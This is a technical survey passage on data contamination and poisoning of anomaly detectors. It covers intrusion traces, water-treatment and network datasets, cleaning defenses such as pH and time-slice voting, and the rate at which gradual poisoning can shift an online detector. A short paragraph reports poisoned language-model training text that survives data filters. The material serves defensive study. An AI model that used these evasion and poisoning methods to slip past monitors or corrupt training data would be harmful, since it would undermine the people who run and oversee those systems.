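All these precautions keep intruders away from a program during learning, but they do not protect against malicious code that comes with the program. The tampered mail program, for example, runs the same code on a golden machine as on any other.

A thorough test suite can make matters worse. Suppose the tampered program opens a connection to copy the address book only when someone imports contacts. If a brief test never imports contacts, the policy omits that connection and enforcement will block it. A suite that exercises every menu item triggers the connection, so the policy allows it. Broader coverage reduces false positives for an honest program, but it also increases what a tampered one is allowed to do later.

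A reviewer can check where the program came from and what it did under test. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which show who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature will still be valid, however, if an attacker altered the program before the publisher signed it. A reviewer can also compare the recorded behavior with that of a copy from another source, as Handrick and colleagues did with repackaged Android apps, but this comparison is reliable only if the other copy is clean.

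## What attacks in the training data do to an anomaly detector

When an attack gets into the training record despite these precautions, the damage depends on how the detector uses the record. Some detectors list everything that happened, so they treat an attack that occurred once as normal from then on. Others summarize the record, so the damage depends on the attack's share of it and the kind of summary. Medvet and Bartoli (2007), in *On the Effects of Learning Set Corruption in Anomaly-based Detection*, trained a detector for defaced websites on deliberately corrupted data and complained that people usually assumed training data was free of attacks.

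### A detector that stores every sequence

The detector that Hofmeyr and colleagues ran on the print program lpr is a good place to start because it only looks things up. It uses the order of a program's system calls and ignores their details, such as which file the program opened. During training, it slides a window of k calls along the trace, one call at a time, and stores every distinct sequence that appears in the window. The paper's example is a program that makes seven calls (mmap makes a file's contents available in memory):

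open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

With k = 3, the window has five positions. The first and last positions contain the same sequence, so the store ends up with four:

- open, read, mmap
- read, mmap, mmap
- mmap, mmap, open
- mmap, open, read

To check a new trace, the detector slides the same window over it and counts mismatches, the sequences that are not in the store. Hofmeyr and colleagues change the sixth call from read to mmap. The trace now contains "mmap, open, mmap" and "open, mmap, mmap", which are not in the store, so two of its five windows are mismatches, or 40%.

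If the altered trace is an attack that ran once during training, the store grows from four sequences to six, and the attack's mismatch count is zero the next time it runs. The table shows the counts for this attack and two invented variants.

| Trace | Mismatches, clean store | Mismatches, contaminated store |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, mmap, mmap | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Variant A: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, mmap, open | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
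| Variant B: open, mmap, mmap, open, mmap, mmap, open | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Variant A still has a mismatch because the window "open, mmap, open" never occurred in training. The full trace of Variant B never occurred in training either, but each of its windows did, so the detector treats it as normal.

To limit false positives, Hofmeyr and colleagues also counted the positions in which each new sequence differs from the closest stored one. For the print data, they used sequences of ten calls and raised an alarm at four or more differences. With this threshold, storing an attack sequence also prevents alarms for similar sequences. A variant of the attack raises no alarm if each of its sequences differs from some stored sequence in at most three positions.

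To hide an attack completely, contaminated training data must contain all of the attack's abnormal sequences, but there may be few of them. The attack on lpr caused about 11,000 mismatches against the store built at MIT, and these came from only 17 distinct sequences. Adding those 17 to the several hundred already in the store would have hidden the attack. The other real intrusions in the study also looked mostly normal, with mismatches in 1% to 38% of their windows.

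An attack may not repeat itself exactly. Most of the intrusions gave identical or nearly identical results on each run, but two remote runs of one attack on the mail server sendmail produced 529 and 387 mismatches. A detector whose store was contaminated by one of these runs might still flag the other, but Hofmeyr and colleagues did not test this.

Distrusting rare sequences does not always keep an attack out of what a detector learns as normal. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, a later comparison of methods by Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, tested a detector that treated a sequence as a mismatch if it made up less than 0.001% of the training data. For the MIT print data, with about 569,000 system calls in training, a sequence had to occur six times to count as normal. For the login program, with fewer than 9,000 calls, one occurrence was enough, so the rule offered no protection.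 It would not have kept the print attack's sequences out of the store either, because that attack repeats its few abnormal sequences hundreds of times.

The modified detector consistently did worse than the other methods, including the plain store. Legitimate programs also do rare things, and the rule turned these into false alarms. Warrender and colleagues trained on clean data, so they measured the rule's drawbacks but not how much it helps when the training data contain an attack.

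### When the attack's share matters

Statistical detectors estimate how common or typical each kind of behavior is, and their errors depend on how much of the training data comes from attacks. Wu, Zhao and Tian, in *Understanding and Mitigating Data Contamination in Deep Anomaly Detection*, worked out a theory of this in 2022. Let P be the distribution of normal records, Q the distribution of attack records and α the share of attacks in the training data. A model flexible enough to fit its training data exactly learns the mixture

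π = (1 − α)P + αQ.

The detector treats a record as normal if π gives it a high probability. Wu and colleagues measure how well the detector separates the two kinds of record by

D = (average of log π over normal records) − (average of log π over attack records).

A large D means that attacks look much less probable than normal records. The paper's theorem states that D falls as α rises, by an amount at least of quadratic order in α. The bound contains unspecified constants, so an administrator can't use it to calculate how much D would fall at an α of 2%.

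Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of normal record, and the attack always produces the same record. Without contamination, the detector gives the attack record a probability of zero. If attacks make up 0.1% of the training data, the attack record is about as probable as any normal one. At 1% it is about ten times as probable, and the detector would be more likely to raise an alarm about ordinary behavior than about the attack. If the attack instead produced 1,000 equally common kinds of record, it would have to make up half of the training data for each kind to be as probable as a normal one. The more repetitive an attack is, the smaller the share of the training data it needs to look normal, so a worm that sends the same message all day needs a much smaller share than an intruder who does something different each time.

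Wu and colleagues also tested the theory on synthetic data in which rising series of numbers were normal and falling ones were anomalies. As the share of falling series in training rose from 0 to 5%, detection quality declined along a roughly quadratic curve.

The theory assumes a model that can reproduce the mixture exactly. Large neural networks come close, and *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes how these networks memorize the anomalies in contaminated data. A cruder model benefits from being unable to represent a small group of attacks separately.

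### Eleven detectors on water-treatment data

The most systematic recent test is by Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They used SWaT, a dataset of sensor and control readings from a water-treatment testbed during normal operation and during attacks. After preparation it held 449,919 records with 44 measurements each, and 12% of the records came from attacks. They trained 11 detectors on normal records, then trained them again after contaminating those records in one of three ways:

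- Random injection added randomly chosen attack records, labeled as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise slightly altered some of the normal records and added no attacks.

Contamination equaled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set, and the researchers repeated each combination with three random seeds. The table gives the F1 score after clean training and the lowest score across the 12 combinations of contamination kind and amount.

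| Detector | How it judges a record | Clean F1 | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Error when a neural network reconstructs a series of 30 records | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| LOF | How crowded its surroundings are, compared with those of its 20 nearest training records | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| ABOD | Angles to its 10 nearest training records | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error when a neural network reconstructs the record | 0.87 | 0.57 |
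| KNN | Distance to its fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the normal records | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Fit to the main patterns in which measurements vary together | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| HBOS | How common each measurement is, taken separately | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| CBLOF | Distance to large clusters of training records | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation Forest | How few random splits separate it from other records | 0.73 | 0.73 |
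| MCD | Distance from a center estimated without the most extreme records | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The detectors that compare a record with its nearest neighbors did much worse with only 1% random injection. KNN's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.34, ABOD's from 0.87 to 0.31 and LOF's from 0.88 to 0.40. Their worst scores are close to 0.22, the F1 a detector would get on these data by raising an alarm on every record.

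KNN collapsed because it scores a record by the distance to its fifth-nearest training record, so five similar attack records in the training data are enough to make the next one look normal. The 1% condition added about 2,800 attack records to the full training set. KNN is therefore closer to the sequence store than to a statistical summary, because a handful of examples can change its scores however many normal records the training set contains.

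PCA, HBOS, Isolation Forest and the one-class SVM held up because each summarizes the whole training set, so a small group of attacks has little influence. HBOS sorts the values of each measurement into ten bins, and adding 1% more records barely changes how full the bins are. Isolation Forest builds each of its 100 trees from 256 randomly chosen records, and at 1% contamination only two or three of those would be attacks.

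Isolation Forest is more stable, but after clean training it missed 42% of the attack records, against 14% for LOF. An administrator who is sure that the training data is clean would choose LOF, but if just 1% of the training records are attacks, the ranking reverses. PCA and the SVM are a reasonable compromise, since they started above 0.81 and lost less than 0.07.

At low levels of contamination, similarity-targeted injection was often less harmful than random injection, probably because the attack records nearest the average represent only some of the attacks. Feature noise had almost no effect on any detector, but the noise was small and random, so the result doesn't show that these detectors would tolerate someone consistently falsifying a sensor.

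### Network traffic and other data

In *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues (2024) tested six neural-network detectors on network traffic. They trained each detector on normal traffic containing 0%, 5%, 8% or 12% attack records and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table shows how the F1 score changed between 0% and 12% contamination on three of their datasets.

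| Detector | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALAD | 0.95 to 0.83 | 0.89 to 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.35 |
| DAGMM | 0.94 to 0.41 | 0.86 to 0.78 | 0.42 to 0.16 |
| DSEBM | 0.97 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.79 | 0.33 to 0.32 |
| NeuTraLAD | 0.94 to 0.82 | 0.94 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.25 |
| Autoencoder | 0.94 to 0.70 | 0.94 to 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.23 |
| DUAD | 0.97 to 0.91 | 0.93 to 0.79 | 0.57 to 0.43 |

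KDDCUP is more than 20 years old, and its attacks are easy to tell from normal traffic. DUAD did well on it partly because it repeatedly sorts its training data and keeps the parts that look most uniform, which removes some of the attacks. On NSL-KDD, a revision of KDDCUP without the duplicate records, the performance of DUAD and DSEBM dropped about as much as that of the other detectors. In the newer CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data, some attacks closely resemble normal traffic, and every detector performed poorly even after clean training. Attacks in the training data barely changed DSEBM's performance there, but only because it was already poor.

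Contamination can make a detector's alarms less accurate without causing it to miss more attacks. On KDDCUP, DSEBM caught about 99% of the attacks at every level of contamination, but the share of its alarms that were real attacks fell from 94% to 87%. DAGMM missed more attacks, and its alarms also became less accurate. It estimates which regions of the data are dense, and the attack records shifted that estimate so that some normal traffic fell in regions that looked sparse.

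The difference between neighbor-based detectors and Isolation Forest also appears outside water treatment. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) compared detectors on 47 datasets from many fields using AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal record. With contaminated instead of clean training data, AUROC was lower for LOF (65% instead of 83%) and KNN (74% instead of 85%), but only slightly lower for Isolation Forest (76% instead of 80%). The clean and contaminated tests divided the data differently, so contamination does not account for the whole gap. Two of the weaker detectors scored about ten points higher with contaminated data, which is hard to explain by contamination.

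### What the tests assume

Both security studies used labeled attacks to set the alarm threshold, which favors the defender. Ozbek and colleagues chose a new threshold for each contaminated detector, using a clean validation set with every attack labeled. Nkashama and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score on a labeled fifth of the test data. An administrator who had such labels could also use them to look for attacks in the training data. Without labels, a common approach is to set the threshold from the detector's scores on the training data, and an attack in that data would then distort both the threshold and the model.

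Other choices make the damage look worse than it might be in practice. Ozbek and colleagues split most of the SWaT records at random, so an attack record in training could come from almost the same moment as one in the test set, which is nearly ideal for hiding the test record from KNN. The injected records also came from the same attacks used in the test. The results therefore apply best to an intruder who returns and repeats the same attack, and are weaker evidence about whether one recorded attack hides a different one.

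It is also unclear which of the tested shares is realistic. Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026), in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, note that people often collect training traffic at routers and gateways where infected devices are already active, and cite an estimate that 2% of residential networks are infected in a given month. But that is a share of networks, while the experiments use shares of records. One infected camera that scans the internet all night may produce more records than all the healthy devices in the house, while a careful intruder may produce a few dozen in a month.

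### Allow rules and stored sequences

An access policy made of exact allow rules works like the sequence store with a window of one call, except that each entry includes the file name or address. The percentages from the SWaT study don't apply to such a policy, because a single observation is enough to create a rule. The number of distinct actions the attack needs matters instead. The print attack needed 17 sequences, and the web shop's intruder needed five rules.

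The policy and the sequence store also let through different variants of an attack. The store ignores file names, so once it contains the sequences of an intruder reading one file, the intruder can read any other file with the same calls. An exact policy blocks the other file but ignores order, so the intruder can repeat the recorded actions in any combination. Generalizing the policy has a similar effect to the distance threshold, since a rule for a whole folder permits actions that resemble the recorded one.

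A policy generator could also use the frequency rule and ignore actions that occurred too rarely during learning. If the shop set the threshold at 0.001% of the 300,000 reads of its home page, the policy would allow reads only of files that were read at least three times. It would block the password file, which the intruder read once, but also a certificate that the server reads once a month. When a detector makes this mistake, the administrator gets a false alarm, but an enforced policy would stop the server from reading its certificate. An intruder who knew the threshold would only have to read the password file three times.

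## Removing attacks from the training data

An administrator who cannot keep attacks out of the training data can try to remove them before the detector learns from it. This is difficult because the data is unlabeled, and someone who could already recognize every attack in it would have little need for a detector. Two systems from the 2000s instead look at when unusual behavior occurs. Both assume that an attack comes in a burst, while normal behavior is spread over the whole learning period.

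### pH and its candidate profile

*Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes pH (process homeostasis), an addition to the Linux kernel that monitors the system calls of every running program. pH grew out of the sequence detector that Forrest built with Hofmeyr. When a program's calls look unfamiliar, pH delays them, and the delay doubles with each recent anomaly.

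pH keeps two profiles for each program. The profile in force determines which calls count as anomalous, and new behavior never changes it directly. The candidate profile takes in everything the program does, anomalous or not. It replaces the profile in force when a user approves it, when the program has run long enough without adding anything new, or when the program's anomalies exceed a set total. pH needs the last rule because legitimate behavior changes, and without it pH might go on slowing down a harmless program until someone stepped in.

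Because the profiles are separate, pH can erase the candidate profile without changing the one in force. It does so when the number of anomalous calls among a program's last 128 exceeds a limit, which was 12 in the experiments. pH then continues to treat the attack's calls as anomalies.

Clustering is a better signal of an attack than the total number of anomalies because a hijacked program behaves mostly as usual, as it did in Hofmeyr's tests. In every intrusion that Somayaji and Forrest had studied, the unfamiliar calls came close together. This makes sense if the intruder makes the program run code it doesn't normally run, since that code makes its calls one after another. An ordinary problem, such as a full disk, more often causes a few strange calls before the program returns to its routine. A busy server can accumulate dozens of these over a month, so a high total alone is weak evidence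 of an attack.

Scattered anomalies count toward the second limit, the number after which pH accepts the new behavior. Somayaji and Forrest advise a limit below 10 on a new system, whose first profiles probably contain too little normal behavior, and at least 20 once the system has settled, so that pH does not learn attacks. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, uses a default of 30 and a more cautious procedure, in which pH cancels a program's current profile when the program exceeds the limit but adopts the candidate profile only after a week with no new behavior.

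He illustrates the two limits with a program that produces 20 anomalies each time it runs. If no more than 10 of them fall within any 128 calls, the second run brings the total to 40 and pH cancels the profile. If all 20 fall close together, pH erases the candidate, resets the total to zero and keeps delaying the program on every run until someone intervenes.

The print attack from the MIT recordings stays below the first limit and exploits the second. Its first run produces four anomalies, the next 999 produce two each, and the last produces seven, all well below 12. With the limit on the total set at 30, pH would cancel the profile during the fifteenth of the 1,001 runs. By then the candidate would have recorded the attack's calls, which would go into the next profile. Raising the limit to 2,500 would keep pH responding, but Somayaji estimated that the delays would hold up the attack for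 less than an hour.

Shorter attacks can also stay under the limit of 12. An attack on `named`, a name server program, produced seven anomalies in one version and five in another. pH has a separate setting that can stop this attack by delaying a suspicious program when it tries to start another, but the calls made up to that point would remain in the candidate. Somayaji suggests a limit of 5 or 6 for more aggressive protection. A limit of 6 would have erased the candidate after the first version but not after the second.

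The reset also does nothing during the first learning period, because pH counts anomalies only against a profile in force and a new program has none. An intruder's new calls at that stage cause no anomalies and only restart the week of waiting. If the intruder then does nothing else new, the first profile will include the attack. pH therefore protects a program that already has a clean profile from learning an attack later, but it cannot produce a clean profile from contaminated data.

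### Time slices that vote

In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, used the timing of attacks to clean the first recording itself. Their method works with any detector that can label an item as normal or abnormal:

1. Divide the training data into N slices of time and train a small model on each.
2. Test every item against every small model. Let L(j, i) be 1 if model i finds item j abnormal and 0 if it finds it normal.
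3. Give each item the score

   score(j) = [w(1) L(j, 1) + … + w(N) L(j, N)] / [w(1) + … + w(N)],

   where w(i) is the weight of model i. The weights can all be equal, or each can be the number of items in that model's slice.
4. Keep the items whose score is at most a threshold V, and train the final model on them. Train a second model, of abnormal traffic, on the rest.

If an attack occurred in only a few slices, the models trained on those slices classify it as normal and the others classify it as abnormal. If p is the largest share of models that any one attack contaminates, that attack's score is 1 − p. The method removes it only if 1 − p > V, or equivalently p < 1 − V.

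Suppose the web shop applies this to its 14 days of recorded requests, with one slice per day, equal weights and V = 0.35. Assume also that each small model accepts only requests that occurred on its own day.

| Request | Days on which it occurs | Models that find it abnormal | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The home page | 14 | 0 | 0 | Kept |
| The intruder's upload of help.php | 1 | 13 | 0.93 | Removed |
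| A supplier's monthly price update | 1 | 13 | 0.93 | Removed |
| An attack repeated on 9 days | 9 | 5 | 0.36 | Removed |
| An attack repeated on 10 days | 10 | 4 | 0.29 | Kept |

The vote cannot distinguish the price update from the intruder's upload, so the next price update will cause a false alarm. Cretu and colleagues accept this because they wanted to remove rare items as well as attacks. They argued that rare items, such as the random part of a web cookie, give a detector no information about the site.

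They tested the method on about 500 hours of real traffic, some four million packets, from three servers. According to Ciocarlie's thesis, described below, the servers belonged to a university computer science department, where www carried the department's home page, www1 the students' pages and lists the mailing lists. They built 100 small models from the first 300 hours, one for each three-hour slice. The models voted on the next 100 hours to produce the cleaned training set, and the last 100 hours served as the test. All three servers had received attacks on the forum software phpBB during the recording, so the test needed no planted attacks.

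Anagram stores the short runs of bytes that occur in training packets and flags a packet if too many of its runs are new. Like the sequence store, it can miss an attack if the training data contains one example of it. Payl learns how often each byte value occurs in packets of a given length, so an attack in the training data shifts its averages. The table shows both detectors' results before and after cleaning the training data.

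| Detector and server | Attack packets detected | Normal packets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% to 100% | 0.07% to 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% to 100% | 0.01% to 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% to 100% | 0.04% to 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% to 77% | 0.84% to 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% to 61% | 6.02% to 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64% to 87% | 64.14% to 2.40% |

Anagram went from missing every attack to catching all of them. Payl improved less, because some of the attacks have byte frequencies close to the site's normal traffic and Payl would miss them even after perfect cleaning. Its 64% false alarm rate on lists came from a faulty average for packets of one length, which cleaning happened to remove.

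Even a small false alarm rate is a burden on a busy server. On www, a 0.34% rate over about 656,000 test packets produces roughly 2,200 false alarms in 100 hours, compared with 70 attack packets. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending suspicious packets to a "shadow" server instead of a person. The shadow server is a copy of the service with extra checks that reveal whether a packet carries out an attack. Heavy checking makes the copy about 44 times slower, so it can handle only a small part of the traffic.

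The perfect scores for Anagram also depend on favorable settings. Cretu and colleagues picked the values of V that gave the best detection, which an administrator without labeled attacks could not do. They also could only measure detection of attacks they had found in the traffic. *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2009), a thesis by the same first author under a later name, works out the slice length and V from the traffic itself, with results comparable to those from the hand-picked values.

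### An attack that occurs in every slice

The method depends on each attack appearing in few slices. To test what happens otherwise, Cretu and colleagues put a packet from one of the forum attacks in every three-hour slice and in the data the models vote on. With V at 0.35, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to 29% on www1, 38% on www and 36% on lists. False alarms stayed the same or fell slightly, so an administrator would have had no sign of the problem.

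The detector missed far more than one packet. The test traffic contained four attacks on the same forum software, so the planted packet presumably either made up most of the attack packets or shared much of its text with the others. Planting all four attacks would probably have hidden them all.

An intruder's traffic is hard to remove if the intruder was present throughout the learning window. No slice shows the machine's behavior without the intruder, so all the small models learn the intruder's regular traffic and vote to keep it. A longer recording helps only if it reaches back to before the intrusion. At V = 0.35, more than 35% of the slices must be free of the attack, so an intruder who has been present for 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, would require about 66 clean days before that. The administrator would have to train on more than six months of traffic, and the site's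 legitimate use has probably changed in that time.

However, a resident intruder may not be active in every slice. Someone who logs in for an hour a day is active in only one or two of that day's eight three-hour slices, so the vote would remove those actions. A backdoor that contacts its operator's server every hour appears in all eight, so its traffic stays in the training data. The detector can still raise an alarm when the intruder does something new, but it loses the signal that would reveal the backdoor on days when the intruder does not log in.

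Varying the attack does not help the intruder much. Cretu and colleagues used a program that rewrites malicious code to make each copy look different. They put 20 copies in each of the 100 slices for www1 and 100 more in the data used for the vote. Every small model classified those 100 as abnormal, because on average 82% of the byte runs in them were new even to models trained on other copies. An attack stays in the training data after the vote only if its copies are similar enough for most of the models to recognize them.

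Ciocarlie suggested two remedies that a site could use on its own. The first is to check a random sample of training packets on the shadow server. An attacker who doesn't know the slice length has to send the attack as often as possible, so the sample is likely to contain it. An attacker with inside knowledge could match the rate of normal traffic, so the second remedy is to send the shadow server the packets about which the models are least certain. The thesis left testing both ideas to future work. The shadow server has an advantage over voting because it classifies a packet by its effect rather than by how common it is. But it detects only certain kinds of attack, and could miss traffic from an already installed backdoor, which may not exploit anything.

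### Comparing abnormal traffic across sites

Cretu and colleagues addressed the long-lasting attack by using evidence from other sites. An attack that lasts throughout one site's recording may be rare at another, where the vote removes it and it becomes part of the model of abnormal traffic. Sites can usefully exchange these models, but not models of normal traffic, because normal traffic differs from site to site.

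They tried two ways of using a model from another site. The direct way deletes from the local model every byte run that also occurs in the other site's abnormal model. The indirect way drops the training packets that the other site's abnormal model recognizes, then trains the local model again. In the test, they contaminated one server's model at a time with each of the four attacks and used the abnormal models from the other two servers.

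| Server | Attacks detected: contaminated, then after either method | Normal packets flagged: contaminated | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 45%, then 100% | 0.10% | 0.24% | 0.10% |
| www | 52%, then 100% | 0.27% | 0.71% | 0.26% |
| lists | 48%, then 100% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.10% |

The direct method took under half a minute, but it also deleted legitimate content that was unusual elsewhere, so false alarms roughly doubled or rose even more. The indirect method avoided this but took between 11 and 33 minutes.

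Cretu and colleagues say that an attacker has to identify every participating site and run the same training attack on all of them over the same period to defeat the comparison. That would take a lot of work against a large group. It may be easier to use an attack that no other site ever sees. The exchange works only if some other site has received the attack and rejected it, as the other two servers had in the experiment. An espionage group that writes its own tools for one target leaves nothing in the other sites' abnormal models. The method should therefore work better against worms and common attack kits than against an intruder interested in one particular organization.

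A dishonest participant could also put another site's legitimate traffic into its own abnormal model, which would make the other site's detector raise false alarms. Cretu and colleagues left this problem to later work.

### Attacks built to pass the filter

The phpBB attackers were presumably not trying to influence a detector. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied attackers who choose their training data to get past a filter. They worked with classifiers, which learn from labeled examples to sort items into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. The defender first removed the 5% of each class that looked most unusual, using one of five filters:

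- distance from the average of the item's class
- distance from that average along the line between the two classes
- how badly a first model, trained on all the data, fits the item
- how far the item departs from the main patterns in the data
- distance to the item's fifth-nearest neighbor

Earlier poisoning attacks failed against these filters, but the new ones use two ideas to avoid removal. The first is to place the poisoned items close together. This gets past a nearest-neighbor filter, just as a few similar attack records made the neighbor-based detectors miss attacks in the water-treatment data. A first model is also more likely to fit a group than a single item. The second idea is for filters based on class averages, which a small group of items barely moves. The attacker calculates how far from the average an item can be without being removed, then searches for the most harmful items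 within that distance.

Adding poisoned items equal to 3% of the clean data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%. This held whichever of the five filters the defender used to remove the poisoned items. The attack had much less effect on two sets of images, raising the error from about 1% to 8% on one and making no appreciable difference on the other, where the classes are easy to separate.

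Koh and colleagues gave the attacker several advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. An intruder on a company network would rarely know all this. They also designed their attacks to cause as many errors as possible, whereas an intruder needs only one kind of attack to look normal, which may well be easier. Koh and colleagues did not test voting by time slice. Voting would work better if the poisoned items were close together in time, so an attacker would have to put similar items in most of the slices, as in Cretu's test.

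### Cleaning methods since 2025

Recent methods still rely on attacks being unusual in some way. Masakuna and colleagues propose a cleaning step that trains a neural network to reproduce each record and tracks how similar the reproduction is to the record over the first rounds of training. It removes records whose similarity changes in an uncommon way before the real detector is trained. Across eight detectors and ten datasets, this raised the F1 score by 11.2% on average, and in the best case it removed all the contamination. Unlike many other methods, it does not require the administrator to know how much of the data is contaminated.

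The method assumes that attack records are sparse once the network has processed them, and it treats anything rare as harmful. If a resident intruder produces many similar records, they might not be sparse, and Koh's attackers placed their items together to avoid sparseness. It is unclear whether such grouping would also defeat this method, because the similarity patterns are harder to control than the records.

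*Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (2025) is closer to slice-and-vote. It trains models on subsets of the data and treats strong disagreement between them as a sign of contamination, but it divides the data at random instead of by time. This makes no difference for an item that occurs once. But if an attack produced a thousand similar records in one afternoon, a random division would put some in every subset, and all the models might accept them. Time slices would keep those records together, so dividing by time seems better for data with timestamps.

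In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues planted backdoors in neural-network intrusion detectors by poisoning as few as one in 100,000 training records. The detectors performed almost normally on clean traffic, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Spelter and colleagues propose automated data cleaning or removing the affected parts of the neural network.

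*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports that existing defenses gave only limited protection against a poisoning attack on malware detectors. One of these defenses trains models on five separate parts of the data and combines the models. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in 92% of cases under one way of labeling the training files. For most combinations of detector and defense, the attack's success rate stayed close to the undefended rate.

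The most pessimistic result concerns language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made poisoned training text that survived 11 defenses applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every sample. Even a defender who knew exactly how they had placed the poison could not filter it out. Draganov and colleagues recommend also examining the trained model. Their attack depends on how language models learn from text written by other models, so it may not carry over to network traffic.

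One way to improve a filter is to give it some verified examples. *SAGE* (2026) reviews defenses by their assumptions and finds that those without trusted examples tend to discard large amounts of clean data. In one earlier evaluation on images, none of five criteria picked out clean data precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack. Trusted examples help less when there are few of them. One method's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the trusted share of the training data shrank from 20% toward 0.5%.

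*SAGE* uses verified examples of both clean and poisoned data, which investigators produce anyway when they respond to an incident. It suits an organization that has found an intruder and wants to retrain its detector on the old recordings. It helps much less when the intruder is still undetected, because there are no verified examples of that attack, and supposedly clean examples from the same machine may contain the intruder's traffic.

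## Gradual poisoning of detectors that keep learning

Most detectors keep learning after the first recording ends, so cleaning that recording is not enough. Legitimate behavior changes. For example, web traffic differs between noon and midnight, and programs make new system calls after an update. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which a detector trained on one recording of a water-treatment testbed was useless on a later recording of the same testbed. Operators therefore retrain their detectors every week or so, and some detectors update themselves after every observation.

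When a detector keeps relearning, its learning period never ends. In the formula for the chance that learning overlaps an intrusion, T keeps growing and the chance approaches certainty. The usual safeguard is to learn only from data that raised no alarm, and pH's erasable candidate profile is a more careful version of this. The safeguard stops an attacker from sending the attack itself and waiting for the detector to get used to it. But the attacker can still send something slightly unusual, wait until the detector has learned it, and then send something a little more unusual.

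### How fast an attacker can move an average

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how fast gradual poisoning can proceed against a very simple detector. The detector represents each observation, such as a web request, as a point whose coordinates are measurements of that observation. It stores the average c of n past points, accepts a new point if it is within distance r of c, and then updates the average.

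Suppose the attack lies at a distance of 4r from the average. The detector will accept it once the average has moved 3r toward it. A point farther away than r is rejected and teaches the detector nothing, so the attacker's best choice is a point exactly r from the current average, in the direction of the attack. If the detector keeps all its data, and c stands for the average's position along that line, the new average is

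(n × c + (c + r)) / (n + 1) = c + r/(n + 1).

The next point moves the average by r/(n + 2), the one after that by r/(n + 3), and so on. After i points the average has moved by at most r × ln(1 + i/n), so moving it by D radii takes about n × (e^D − 1) points. With n = 1,000 and D = 3, that is about 19,000 points.

A detector that has to adapt can't keep all its data. If it stores a fixed number n of points and each new one replaces a point at the center, every attack point moves the average by r/n, where r is the detector's radius, however many came before. With n = 1,000, moving the average by 3r takes 3,000 points. Kloft and Laskov prove the same two results. After i attack points, the shift is at most ln(1 + i/n) radii if the detector keeps all its data, and i/n radii if its memory is fixed.

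| Distance to move the average, in radii | Points needed if the detector keeps all data | Points needed if each replaces one at the center |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 200 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 22 million | 10,000 |

At one request per second, sending 19,000 points takes a little over five hours, so keeping all the data protects a website only against attacks that look very different from normal traffic. It also makes the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes in traffic. Once the detector has stored 20,000 points, each new customer request moves the average by only a twenty-thousandth of the distance between them.

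The first row is probably the most realistic for web attacks. Kloft and Laskov measured how far 20 kinds of attack from the testing tool Metasploit lay outside a detector's boundary. The distances ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 radii, a range in which the two columns hardly differ. The attacks were this close partly because the researchers had made everything except the malicious content resemble ordinary requests, as a careful attacker might. In a test with 250 stored requests, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of them, or fewer than 90.

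That test used a detector that discards the stored point most similar to the new one. The average still moved steadily in the attacker's direction, about half as fast as under the simple rule, although this rule looks safer because it preserves the variety of the stored data. In simulations with many measurements per point, the average moved faster than under the simple rule. Discarding the oldest point or a random one doesn't help either.

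### When other people's data pulls the average back

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. On a working server, customers send requests too, and these pull the average back toward its original position. Suppose a share ν of the new points comes from the attacker and the average has already moved by D radii. An attack point moves it forward by 1/n radii, and a legitimate point moves it back by D/n on average. The movement stops when the two balance:

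ν × 1/n = (1 − ν) × D/n, which gives D = ν/(1 − ν).

However long the attack lasts, the expected shift never exceeds this value. An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the average by 0.05 radii, and one who sends half can move it by one radius. Moving it by 3 radii takes three quarters of the traffic. This guarantee is much stronger than the one from keeping all the data, where an attacker can move the average further by continuing for longer.

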